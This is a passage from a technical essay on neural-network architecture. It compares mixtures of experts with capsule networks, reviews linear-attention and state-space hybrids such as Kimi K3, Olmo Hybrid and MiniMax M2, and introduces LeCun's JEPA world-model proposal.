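The low-budget mixture slightly outperformed the LSTM with a seventeenth of the operations, but it still needed about an eighth of the GPU time. This is partly because the operation count excludes the output layer. The rest of the difference is because the mixture used the GPUs less efficiently, with each sustaining 0.74 trillion operations per second, compared with 1.09 trillion for the LSTM.

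The advantage also grew with the amount of data. On a larger collection of 100 billion words, a mixture with 65,536 experts reached a perplexity 39 percent lower than that of a conventional model with the same computing budget. Doubling that number of experts made the results worse.

On translation tests, the mixture-of-experts model scored about one BLEU point higher than Google's existing system, with less than half the operations per word. Five months later, the transformer scored higher still on the same tests without using experts. Noam Shazeer co-wrote both papers, and the two designs can be combined by replacing the feed-forward network in each transformer layer with a mixture of experts.

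### From GShard to the open-weight models

Noam Shazeer and other Google researchers combined mixture of experts with the Transformer in GShard (2020), a translation model with 600 billion parameters, and Switch Transformer (2021), which reached 1.6 trillion. GShard included software that divided a model across thousands of TPU cores with few changes to the model's code. Switch Transformer sent each token to a single expert, which simplified routing and reduced communication between devices.

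Other laboratories were slower to follow, and even Google trained PaLM, its 540-billion-parameter model of 2022, without a mixture of experts. The design became common among open-weight models only after the French company Mistral released Mixtral in December 2023 and DeepSeek released V3 a year later.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2023 | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
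| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 | 2025 | about 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3% |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 4.4% |
| A model for Indian languages | 2026 | 31.7 billion | 3.3 billion | 10% |

Mixtral has 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion for each token, because it chooses two of eight experts in each layer. These totals imply that each expert, counted across all layers, has about 5.7 billion parameters and that the parts every token uses have about 1.7 billion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Mixtral as matching Llama 2, a conventional model of 70 billion parameters, with the computation of a 13-billion-parameter model. It also notes the main drawback, that all 47 billion parameters have to be in memory. This matters more to someone running the model alone than to a company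 serving thousands of users at once, whose requests keep all the experts in use.

The last model in the table, described in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), has 128 experts in each of 23 layers and runs six of them per token, plus one that always runs. The experts hold 94 percent of its parameters. Most of its other layers use Mamba, a modern relative of the recurrent network and a rival of the transformer, instead of attention. Designers have therefore used mixtures of experts with LSTMs, transformers and Mamba, which suggests that the method's success does not depend on any one of these.

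The engineering problems of 2017 remain. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four machines and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each GPU for communication. The benefits of extra parameters are also limited. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), which compared mixtures with conventional models of up to a billion active parameters, found that mixtures overfit more when they see the same data repeatedly. Shazeer's team had a similar problem in 2017. Their multilingual translator improved on Google's for 11 of 12 language pairs but did worse from English to Korean, apparently because it had seen a small set of examples too often.

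### How capsules route their outputs

A unit in a convolutional network outputs one number, which indicates how strongly it has detected a feature. Many such networks then use pooling, which keeps the strongest response in each small area and discards its exact position. Hinton had long objected to this, because recognising a face depends on where the nose and mouth are in relation to each other.

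Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, used small groups of units called capsules. All three worked at Google Brain in Toronto. A capsule outputs a vector, whose length represents the probability that an object or part is present and whose direction represents properties such as position, size and tilt. To keep the length below 1, the network "squashes" the capsule's total input s:

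v = (|s|² / (1 + |s|²)) × (s / |s|).

An input of length 0.5 becomes an output of length 0.2, and an input of length 3 becomes 0.9. The direction stays the same.

Capsules for parts send their outputs to capsules for whole objects. Each part capsule i multiplies its output uᵢ by a learned matrix Wᵢⱼ to predict the output of each object capsule j. For example, a capsule that has detected a nose predicts the position and tilt of a face. If the capsules for the mouth and eyes predict the same position and tilt, a face is probably there.

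Routing by agreement finds such matches by repeating a short calculation. Each pair of capsules has a score, which starts at zero. The network applies softmax to each lower capsule's scores to get coupling coefficients that add up to 1. Every parent sums the predictions it receives, weighted by these coefficients, and squashes the result. The network then adds the dot product of each prediction and the parent's output to the score for that pair.

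If a lower capsule has two possible parents, A and B, its coefficients start at 0.50 each. Dot products of 0.8 with A and −0.2 with B raise A's coefficient to 0.73, and dot products of 0.9 and −0.3 in the next round raise it to 0.90. Sabour and colleagues recommended three rounds. *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* (2024) points out that the network must repeat these rounds for every image, both in training and in use.

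Routing between capsules resembles attention, and *An Algorithm for Routing Capsules in All Domains* (2019) describes one version of it as a kind of attention in which output capsules compete for the input capsules. But attention calculates its weights once per layer and uses the same few matrices for every word, whereas Sabour's network repeats the calculation and has a separate matrix for each pair of capsules.

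### Results on small images

The first results were good on handwritten digits:

| Test | Capsule network's error | Convolutional network's error |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.25% | 0.39% |
| Two digits overlapping by about 80% | 5.2% | 8.1% |
| Digits rotated, stretched or skewed in ways not used in training | 21% | 34% |

On MNIST, the capsule network had 8.2 million parameters, compared with 35.4 million for the network it was tested against. Three rounds of routing were better than one only when the network was also trained to redraw each digit. Without that task, the error rate was 0.35 percent with three rounds and 0.34 percent with one. Routing made more difference on the overlapping digits, where three rounds cut the error rate from 7.5 to 5.2 percent.

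Capsules did worse on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Seven capsule networks combined had an error of 10.6 percent, which Sabour and colleagues compared to the first results of convolutional networks on the dataset. By 2017, the best convolutional networks had errors below 4 percent. The capsule network was built to account for everything in an image, and the backgrounds were too varied for that. Its inventors said capsules probably needed "a lot more small insights" before they could beat a highly developed technology.

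### Why capsules ran slowly on accelerators

Barham and Isard, two systems researchers at Google, tried to work with capsules and found that the software made this difficult. In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), they argued that engineers were doing an excellent job of speeding up five-year-old benchmarks while making new ideas harder to explore. Accelerators favour large kernels that experts have optimised by hand. Programming languages then develop around those kernels, which leaves little reason to support anything else.

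According to Adrian Colyer's 2019 summary of the paper, capsules ran reasonably well on ordinary processors, but no fast kernel existed for them on GPUs or TPUs. Compilers that generate kernels automatically could handle only small pieces of a program and often produced slow code. In one test on an ordinary convolution, the code was still eight times slower after an hour of searching. The best practical option was to build capsules from operations that TensorFlow and PyTorch already supported, but this meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary.

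Better kernels removed part of the handicap, at least for the small original network. Colyer reports that Facebook's Tensor Comprehensions compiler took about 17 minutes to find code faster than a hand-written version, though a full network needs many kernels. Nair and Jiang (2018), two students working on a Princeton project, used the same compiler to make training 2.2 times faster in *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*.

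Capsule networks needed a lot of computation and memory partly because of their design. In the network for digits, each of the 1,152 lower capsules makes a prediction of 16 numbers for each of ten parents, which comes to 184,320 numbers per image before routing begins. With the 1,000 categories of ImageNet and no other changes, the total would be 18.4 million. Storing these for a batch of 128 images would take 9.4 gigabytes at four bytes per number, when the best GPUs of 2017 had about 16 gigabytes. Larger images would need more capsules and still more memory. Later versions reduced these requirements by sharing matrices or connecting each capsule to fewer parents.

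### Attempts to scale capsules

Hinton kept working on capsule networks after the 2017 paper. He published a new routing method in 2018, and VentureBeat reported in 2019 that he, Sabour and researchers at Oxford had built a capsule network that beat leading algorithms at classifying images without labels. In 2021 he proposed GLOM, a related design without routing. Other groups tried at least six other routing methods.

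None of this produced a competitive image classifier. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best capsule result on ImageNet was 60.07 percent accuracy, compared with about 90 percent for the best convolutional networks and transformers. The comparison exaggerates the difference between the designs, because the leading models had also trained on huge additional image collections. But a single AlexNet, trained on two gaming graphics cards, had reached about 59 percent in 2012.

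Mitterreiter's group trained 121 versions of the network to find out why. In one with 16 capsules in each of its first four layers, an average of only 7.0 capsules in the third layer and 5.9 in the fourth ever became active. Capsules in the second and third layers sent their output to fewer than two parents on average across all the images, so the routes were almost fixed, although they were supposed to differ from image to image. The group traced the inactive capsules to error signals that became too small to train them, and concluded that the design would most likely never scale beyond toy examples.

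Other tests cast doubt on the design. Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network Is Not More Robust Than Convolutional Network*, examined its components separately and found that some worked against each other. Two of the same researchers had earlier found that removing routing made the network better at handling distorted images, one of the tasks routing was meant to help with. *Vanishing Activations* (2023) reports that accuracy stops improving and eventually falls as layers are added. *Masked Capsule Autoencoders* (2024) improved on earlier capsule results by first training the network to fill in hidden parts of images, but still described scaling to realistic images as an unsolved problem.

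### Hardware, engineering or merit

Hooker uses capsules as a modern example of an idea that specialised chips make harder to pursue. The slow kernels probably discouraged people from trying larger versions, but they cannot explain the inactive capsules or the fixed routes. Those are failures in what the network learned, and they would have occurred on a faster chip too.

Mixtures of experts did not suit the hardware well either. GPUs are much better at arithmetic than at branching, and the low-compute mixture used them less efficiently than an LSTM did. But an expert is an ordinary network made of matrix multiplications, so existing kernels could run it. Engineers had to work out how to move data between experts, and their solutions worked for any expert. In capsule networks, by contrast, the unusual operations were in the innermost part of the calculation.

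Google clearly invested more in mixtures of experts than in capsules, with several teams working on mixtures for years, but much of this investment followed from the results. In January 2017 the company could see that mixtures offered a large saving on translation, a product used by millions of people. Capsules offered better recognition of overlapping digits. Even a manager with no prejudice in favour of established methods would easily have chosen to build custom software for mixtures.

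The two original papers already showed a difference in merit at scale. The advantage of mixtures grew with the amount of data, while capsules had an advantage on digits but lost it on small photographs. This difference seems the best single explanation for what happened, with hardware as a secondary cause because it made capsules slower to improve. The explanation applies to the capsule networks that people built, but not necessarily to the general idea. Deep networks in the 1990s also suffered from shrinking error signals, and researchers eventually found simple remedies. With fast capsule kernels, researchers might have tried more remedies for capsules by now.

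### What prestige could and could not provide

Capsules had at least as much prestige behind them as mixtures did. Hinton, who had promoted capsules for years, was the senior figure on that project, while Shazeer led the work on mixtures. In March 2026, the paper-ranking service Paper Digest still listed the capsule paper as the 14th most influential from NeurIPS 2017, where the transformer paper also appeared. The ranking is a crude measure, but it is consistent with the large number of follow-up studies.

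Hinton's reputation got capsules a much more thorough hearing than an unknown inventor could have expected, but it did not get them a very large training run or kernels that other groups could rely on. Capsules are evidence that a famous advocate is not enough to secure a laboratory's full resources, even inside a company that could easily afford them. They don't show what happens when a laboratory puts those resources behind a weak design, because Google never did that.

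Comparing the two designs cannot show which of the possible causes mattered, because mixtures of experts had the advantage in nearly all of them. They ran mostly on existing kernels, improved a commercial product and did better as the data grew. They were also used mainly on text, where unlabelled training data was plentiful, while capsules were used on images. A fairer test of the hardware explanation would give capsule and convolutional networks equally good kernels and the same training budget on large photographs, and allow researchers time to fix any problems that appeared.

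Mixtures of experts were also easier to adopt than many new architectures, because a laboratory could add experts to its transformer while keeping its attention kernels, its data and most of its training methods. The success of mixtures shows that a major change can spread when it leaves most of the existing architecture in place, but it is much weaker evidence that designs replacing attention could spread.

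## State-space models and linear attention as rivals to the transformer

State-space models and linear attention are attempts to replace attention, which mixtures of experts keep. Like the recurrent networks of 2017, they compress all the preceding text into a memory of fixed size, so processing long texts takes much less computation. Unlike an LSTM, they train in parallel. They are the best current test of how firmly the field is locked in to the transformer, because they compete with its central operation and several large laboratories have now had to decide whether to use them.

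### What long texts cost

Attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. This matters for agents, models that carry out long tasks by using tools, because the record of one task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Memory is the other expense. To avoid repeating work, a transformer stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens while it generates text. Designers already save space by letting several queries share each key and value. The M2 model from the Chinese company MiniMax, for example, has 48 query heads but only eight key-value heads in each of its 62 layers, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). Take a similar model with 60 layers and eight key-value heads, whose keys and values each consist of 128 two-byte numbers. Each token then takes up

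60 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 245,760 bytes,

where one 2 is for storing both a key and a value and the other is for the two bytes. A million tokens need about 246 gigabytes. That is more than three 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold, and it serves only one user.

If one layer in four keeps full attention, the figure falls to about 61 gigabytes. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives about one megabyte per layer for the fixed-size memory in its model. At that size, the other 45 layers would add roughly 50 megabytes, however long the text.

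Sliding-window attention and sparse attention are milder remedies that keep the softmax. In sliding-window attention, each token attends only to a short stretch of preceding text, perhaps 128 or 4,096 tokens. In sparse attention, each token attends to a selection of tokens that can come from any part of the text, which reduces arithmetic but does not by itself reduce storage.

### How a fixed-size memory works

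A state-space model updates its memory h with each new token x:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ.

Aₜ controls how much of the old memory to keep, and Bₜ controls what to write. An older recurrent network applies a non-linear function to the result, which forces it to work through the text in order. Without that function, two updates combine into one of the same form:

hₜ = (AₜAₜ₋₁)hₜ₋₂ + (AₜBₜ₋₁xₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ).

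A computer can therefore combine neighbouring updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Combining 1,024 updates this way takes about ten rounds.

Early state-space models used the same A and B for every token. If the memory is a single number and A is always 0.9, only half a percent of what the model stored 50 tokens ago remains. In Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in December 2023, A and B depend on the current token, so the model can learn to keep a name in memory while it processes filler.

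Linear attention leads to almost the same calculation from the other direction. Removing the softmax lets the model add each key and value to a single matrix S, as Schmidhuber's fast-weight networks did. Newer versions differ mainly in how they forget. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, write three of them like this:

| Mechanism | Update | How it forgets |
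|---|---|---|
| Lightning Attention | Sₜ = γSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ | At a fixed rate γ |
| Mamba-2 | Sₜ = γₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ | At a rate that depends on the token |
| Gated DeltaNet | Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ | As Mamba-2, and it erases the old value stored under the same key |

Suppose the model stores the value 5 under some key and later stores 7 under the same key. Lightning Attention returns the sum, 12, if nothing fades in between, while Gated DeltaNet with β = 1 returns 7. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, developed a variant of Gated DeltaNet called Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). It has a separate rate of forgetting for each row of the matrix instead of one for each head, as *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) explains.

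### What the memory loses

A fixed-size memory can hold only a limited amount of information, whatever rule updates it, whereas a transformer's store of keys and values grows with the text. The memory of one KDA head in Moonshot's K3 model is a 128-by-128 matrix, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. At two bytes per number, the matrix holds 262,144 bits. A token picked at random from a vocabulary of 200,000 takes about 17.6 bits to record, so the matrix could store at most around 15,000 random tokens exactly. The practical limit is higher because ordinary text is far more predictable and a model has many heads.

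Merrill and colleagues tested this by giving small models a list of ones and zeros and asking for a single entry, so guessing would score 50 percent. A network with only Gated DeltaNet layers scored 83 percent with 64 entries and 68 percent with 128, while the transformer was nearly perfect.

The results reversed when the models had to follow a long series of changes to a few variables. The transformer got worse quickly as the series grew, while Gated DeltaNet stayed close to perfect. This depended on a small modification, replacing β with 2β, which lets an update flip the sign of a stored value instead of only shrinking it. The network can then track a switch that someone repeatedly turns on and off, which is a form of the parity problem from Minsky and Papert's book. On a task that needed both skills, the transformer and the recurrent network each deteriorated, but a hybrid with layers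 of both kinds solved it. Laboratories therefore have a technical reason to mix the two, apart from any preference for attention.

### Controlled comparisons

Gu and Dao reported that a Mamba model of about three billion parameters matched transformers twice its size. In 2024, Roger Waleffe and colleagues, a mostly Nvidia team that included Gu and Dao, ran a much larger test, training models of 8 billion parameters on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Pure Mamba models equalled the transformer on many tasks but were worse at copying, looking up numbers in a phone book and learning from examples in the prompt. A hybrid in which 7 percent of the layers were attention beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by an average of 2.65 points.

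Later studies examined how much full attention a hybrid needs. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compared models with three to 24 linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer. It used 340-million-parameter models trained on 20 billion tokens and 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion. The ratio made little difference to general language modelling, but recall improved with more full attention. Many laboratories have since settled on about three linear layers for each full-attention layer.

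Moonshot used that ratio in a much larger test. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, trained mixture-of-experts models with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, using the same recipe for each type of attention. The comparison runs used 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the KDA hybrid scored 51.0, a Gated DeltaNet hybrid 47.9 and full attention 47.2. The KDA hybrid also needed up to 75 percent less memory for keys and values, as expected from the ratio, and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. Moonshot was testing its own invention, but it released the code and the models.

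Merrill and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, had less of a stake in the result. They replaced three quarters of the attention layers in the institute's 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with Gated DeltaNet layers. Both versions trained on between 5.5 and 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid reached the same score as the original on MMLU, an older knowledge test, with 49 percent fewer tokens.

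| Test | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, after pretraining | 23.3 | 27.0 |
| Code, after pretraining | 19.6 | 17.1 |
| Mathematics, after further training | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code, after further training | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, after further training | 36.6 | 43.1 |
| Long-text test (RULER), 4,000 tokens | 95.8 | 92.8 |
| Long-text test (RULER), 64,000 tokens | 70.9 | 76.9 |

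The long-text scores in the table are for models extended to long texts by the same method. Merrill and colleagues highlight a larger gain of 14.1 points at 64,000 tokens, but that includes the effect of a change in how the hybrid handles word positions. The further training also differed, with the hybrid using a newer data mixture and a larger batch size.

They also fitted scaling laws to smaller models of each type. At 70 billion parameters, the transformer would need about 1.9 times as many tokens as the hybrid to reach the same loss, up from 1.3 times as many at one billion. The hybrid's advantage grows far more slowly than the transformer's lead over the LSTM, which nearly doubled with each tenfold increase in computation. The hybrid's advantage is also uncertain. For a run of 10²² operations, its predicted loss is 0.042 lower than the transformer's, but the 95 percent confidence interval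 runs from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

Results from Qiao and colleagues make the Olmo comparison look less favourable to recurrence. They compared a transformer with six hybrids, three using sliding windows and three using linear attention or Mamba-2. Most of the models had only 15 to 104 million parameters, excluding vocabulary tables, but some were trained on as many as 1,000 tokens per parameter. With enough training, all seven designs handled long texts about equally well. Limiting the full-attention layers of a trained hybrid to roughly the last 2,000 tokens made its performance on long texts collapse, while the same limit on the other layers made almost no difference. The hybrids relied almost entirely on full attention to use distant text, even when their recurrent layers could in principle remember all of it.

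The hybrids with 2,048-token windows were the slowest to learn to use distant information, apparently because a large window already lets a model predict most words. Merrill and colleagues replaced sliding-window layers in Olmo 3 that had 4,096-token windows. Some of their hybrid's advantage on long texts may therefore have come from removing an unhelpful kind of attention, and a transformer with smaller windows might have closed part of the gap.

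### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax was the first company to use linear attention in a very large model. Its MiniMax-Text-01, released in January 2025, had 456 billion parameters and seven Lightning Attention layers for every layer of full attention. A reasoning model built on it followed in June and needed about a quarter of the computation of DeepSeek-R1 to generate 100,000 tokens, according to a summary of *MiniMax M1*. Yet the company used full attention in every layer of M2, a 229.9-billion-parameter model trained on 29.2 trillion tokens and released in October 2025.

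The reversal surprised many people, and LMSYS (2025), the group behind a popular program for running language models, invited MiniMax to explain it. Haohai Sun, in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, gave the reasons of the team that trained M2, and the company's technical report later repeated most of them. They fall on both sides of the question of merit against support:

| Reason | Merit or missing complement |
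|---|---|
| At larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at reasoning that combines several facts | Merit |
| Linear attention is more sensitive to low-precision numbers | Some of each: rounding errors build up in the memory, but engineers can store it more precisely |
| Existing kernels leave the GPU waiting for data, even in training | Complement |
| Software could not reuse the work on a shared opening text (prefix caching) | Complement |
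| Nobody had worked out how to combine it with speculative decoding, in which a fast model drafts tokens for the main model to check | Complement |
| Standard benchmarks missed the weakness | Complement |

Ordinary software such as prefix caching can favour the incumbent architecture. Many requests to a coding agent begin with the same files. A transformer's stored keys and values for the first 1,000 tokens stay the same whatever follows, so a server can reuse them up to any point. A recurrent model that has processed 1,500 tokens cannot recover its state after 1,000 unless the server saved a copy at that moment. Recurrent models have the same problem in speculative decoding whenever the main model rejects a draft.

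Sun thought all the problems with running the model looked solvable. Sebastian Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, likewise attributes them to current implementations rather than inherent limits. The reasoning deficit is the strongest merit-based argument for full attention, but MiniMax published no scores for it. The small hybrids had matched full attention on the benchmarks of the time, so the small-scale experiments were also misleading in this case.

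MiniMax did publish scores for a different alternative, a version of M2 with sliding-window attention. At 32,000 tokens, it matched full attention on two retrieval tests. At 128,000 tokens, it scored 72 on one of them and 93 on the other, compared with 90 and 99 for full attention. After fine-tuning, it did better on some shorter tasks, but its score on a long customer-service test fell from 32.5 to 21.0.

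Xiaomi reached the opposite conclusion. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) says that sliding-window hybrids match or surpass full attention if the model can also learn to attend to nothing. Sun had ruled out the lack of this ability as the cause of MiniMax's failure. A more likely cause is that MiniMax switched its model to sliding windows partway through training, after it had already trained with full attention. Sun wrote that the heads responsible for retrieval form early and hardly adjust afterwards. If so, the experiment is good evidence against converting that model but weaker evidence about models that train with windows from the beginning.

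MiniMax's experience with linear attention may be out of date too. Lightning Attention, which MiniMax used in seven of every eight layers, decays old information at a fixed rate and cannot overwrite a stored value. Ling-2.6-flash, an open model from April 2026, still uses the same mechanism in the same ratio, according to *Foundation Model Engineering*. MiniMax has since moved to sparse attention for its M3 model, as VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reported. It accepted that full attention takes too much compute for long texts, but looked for a more efficient kind that keeps the softmax.

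### The companies that went ahead

Other companies built hybrids over the same period. AI21's Jamba had combined one attention layer with every seven Mamba layers in 2024. In September 2025, Alibaba released Qwen3-Next, which Dubach describes as the first top-tier model with a hybrid backbone. It has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each layer of full attention, and Alibaba used the same kind of hybrid in Qwen 3.5 in 2026. Nvidia's Nemotron-H models of 2025 use Mamba-2, and about 8 percent of the layers in the largest model use attention. Nvidia makes its money from chips and already employs people who write kernels for them, so it could support an unfamiliar design more cheaply than most model companies.

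Moonshot took the largest step in July 2026, when it announced K3, nine months after Kimi Linear. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* lists 104 billion as active. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls it essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear. K3 has 69 KDA layers and 24 layers of multi-head latent attention, a form of full attention that compresses the keys and values it stores.

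To do this, Moonshot had to produce several things MiniMax had lacked. It wrote and published fast kernels for KDA, built prefix caching for it, and contributed the caching code to vLLM. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) says that more than 90 percent of the input in coding work now comes from the cache. An early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimisation late in development, so AI-written code is already reducing the work needed to move away from the incumbent architecture.

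Moonshot says K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2, its previous large model. But Moonshot also changed the mixture-of-experts layers, the training method and the data, so how much of the gain came from linear attention is unknown. The company conceded that K3 trailed the best closed models of the time, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 shows that a hybrid can work at this scale, but not that a transformer with the same budget would have been worse.

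### What open-weight models use in late 2026

By November 2026, the makers of large open-weight models had not settled on one replacement for full attention:

| Model | Total parameters | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 69 KDA layers, 24 full |
| Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1.02 trillion | Sliding-window and full |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.4 | about 750 billion | Sparse, with some sliding windows |
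| Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 34 KDA layers, 11 sparse |
| MiniMax's M2 | 230 billion | Full in all 62 layers |
| AliceAI-Foundation | 80 billion | KDA and full, three to one |

Sliding windows are probably the most common choice. Raschka's *attention mechanism distribution* lists 27 models that mix them with full attention, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma. Sparse attention is becoming more common, partly through DeepSeek's version, in which a small learned component selects which tokens to attend to. Moonshot adopted it in K3.1 Pro on 4 November, replacing full attention in the 24 layers that still used it. In those layers, each token now attends to at most 2,048 earlier positions.

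Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* shows that Z.ai used KDA, Moonshot's form of linear attention, in its smaller model. But his *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists only sparse attention and sliding windows for GLM-5.4, dated 23 November. Either Z.ai doubts that linear attention is good enough for its largest model, or it planned the two models separately.

Companies mostly do not disclose the designs of the leading closed models, and LLM Switchboard's public catalogue, *Model architectures*, lists many of them as undisclosed. Dubach cites a 2025 survey that found no non-transformers among the top ten models on any major benchmark, but for closed models such a count depends on what the companies choose to disclose. OpenAI, Google or Anthropic may already use linear attention. Outsiders can trace a change of architecture only in open models, most of which come from Chinese companies.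 Those companies have less access to the best chips, so they have a stronger reason to save computation.

### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models start with a passage of blanks or noise and fill it in over several rounds, working on many positions at once instead of writing one token at a time. LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size and outperformed GPT-4o at completing text in reverse order. Dubach reports that Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion generates 1,479 tokens per second. LLaDA's network is itself a transformer, without the mask that hides later tokens, so diffusion competes more with token-by-token generation than with attention. It could still affect the choice of architecture, because a model that revises a whole passage in each round benefits less from a memory built to be read from left to right.

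### Weak lock-in or a compatible rival

The spread of hybrids is some evidence that lock-in is weak. Less than three years after Mamba appeared, about three quarters of the layers in the largest open-weight model used linear attention. Kernels, caching software and most engineers' experience all favoured full attention, but Moonshot moved away from it because the savings on long texts were large enough.

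However, these designs were unusually easy to adopt. Merrill and colleagues note that a Gated DeltaNet head can use the same queries, keys and values as an attention head, so they could replace whole layers without changing the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues describe Kimi Linear as a "drop-in replacement". The tokens, experts, training objective and chips stay the same. A laboratory can test the change in a small model, then a medium one, and revert if it fails, as MiniMax did.

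A laboratory may not need to train a new architecture from scratch. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) deals with converting a trained transformer into a hybrid and then training it further to recover what it lost. The main difficulty is choosing which layers should keep full attention, since there are about 53 trillion ways to choose 15 layers out of 60. Laboratories generally cannot carry trained parameters into a new architecture, but conversion partly allows it, so a laboratory risks much less by trying a new design.

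Attention probably survives in these models more for technical reasons than because of lock-in. Fixed-size memories are bad at exact recall, and in Qiao and colleagues' experiments the full-attention layers handled long-range context. Even so, purely recurrent models may not be as far behind as their absence from the market suggests. Under Merrill and colleagues' scaling laws, a pure Gated DeltaNet model needs more data than a transformer at one billion parameters, but at 70 billion the transformer needs about 1.7 times as much. The 70-billion figure is extrapolated from models of up to about a billion parameters, and it is based on average loss, which can hide poor recall. Few companies have an incentive to test it with a large training run, because a hybrid offers most of the savings at much lower risk.

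Hybrids therefore better support the narrower conclusion that the field readily accepts a rival that fits into the existing model. They cannot show what would happen to a better design that needed new chips, new data and a new training method together, because none of these rivals needed all three. Hybrids also make it harder to say what counts as replacing the transformer, which may matter for a public wager on whether transformers will still lead in January 2027.

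A single laboratory's backing may have had more influence on which linear layer spread. In the AliceAI team's tests on models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA lowered the loss by only about 0.02, though it raised some benchmark scores by several points. Qiao and colleagues found that quite different mechanisms, not including KDA, gave nearly the same results. When the options are this close, free kernels and a proven large model can easily determine which one laboratories adopt, and KDA had both because Moonshot had paid for them. Z.ai and the AliceAI team adopted KDA within about a year of its publication. The AliceAI team's own tests supported the choice, but they were cheaper to run because Moonshot had already released the code.

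## Yann LeCun's world models at Meta and AMI Labs

Yann LeCun, whose convolutional networks read postal codes in 1989, proposes a larger change than replacing attention. He argues that AI systems should learn mainly from video and predict abstract descriptions of what comes next rather than words or pixels. His design runs on ordinary accelerators but needs different data and a different training objective, so a laboratory cannot test it by swapping a few layers of a language model. He was unusually well placed to promote it, having joined Facebook (now Meta) in 2013 to set up its research laboratory, FAIR. He became chief AI scientist in 2018 and shared that year's Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

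### The 2022 proposal

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) starts from the fact that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. A self-driving system may need thousands of trials just to learn that taking a bend too fast will make it skid. LeCun explains the difference by saying that people already have a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen next and what their own actions would change.

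LeCun proposed a system of six modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world, and the world model predicts future states. The cost module gives each state an energy, a number that is higher the worse the state is for the system. This module contains an intrinsic cost, which never changes and covers things like pain, hunger and curiosity, and a critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost. An actor proposes actions, a short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

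To plan, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts where they lead, and the cost module scores the result. Backpropagation through all three shows how to change the actions to lower the cost. The system carries out the first action, observes what happened and plans again. Engineers have used this procedure, called model-predictive control, for decades, and LeCun did not claim that the individual ideas were new.

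### How JEPA works and why it can collapse

The centrepiece is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, LeCun's design for the world model. Suppose x is a video of a car approaching a fork in the road and y is a video of what it does next. One encoder turns x into a list of numbers, sₓ, and another turns y into s_y. A predictor then estimates s_y from sₓ, with help from an extra variable z. Training reduces the error

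E = D(s_y, Pred(sₓ, z)),

where D measures the distance between the two lists. A model that generates video has to predict every leaf on the trees beside the road. JEPA's encoders can leave out the leaves and keep the car's position and speed. The variable z stands for whatever x cannot reveal, such as 0 if the car goes left and 1 if it goes right.

JEPA can fail because its encoders create the target as well as the prediction. If they output (0, 0, 0) for every video and the predictor does the same, the error is zero and the model has learned nothing. A model that predicts pixels cannot fail in this way, because training does not change the pixels. JEPA can also fail if z holds as many numbers as s_y, because the predictor can then copy z and ignore the first video.

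One remedy is to show the model mismatched pairs of videos and train it to give them a high error. LeCun expected this to become impractical, because the number of mismatches needed could grow exponentially with the length of the representation. He preferred adding terms to the training objective to keep sₓ and s_y informative about their inputs and limit the information in z. VICReg, one such method, penalises any number in the representation that hardly varies between examples, and any two numbers that rise and fall together.

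### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arms

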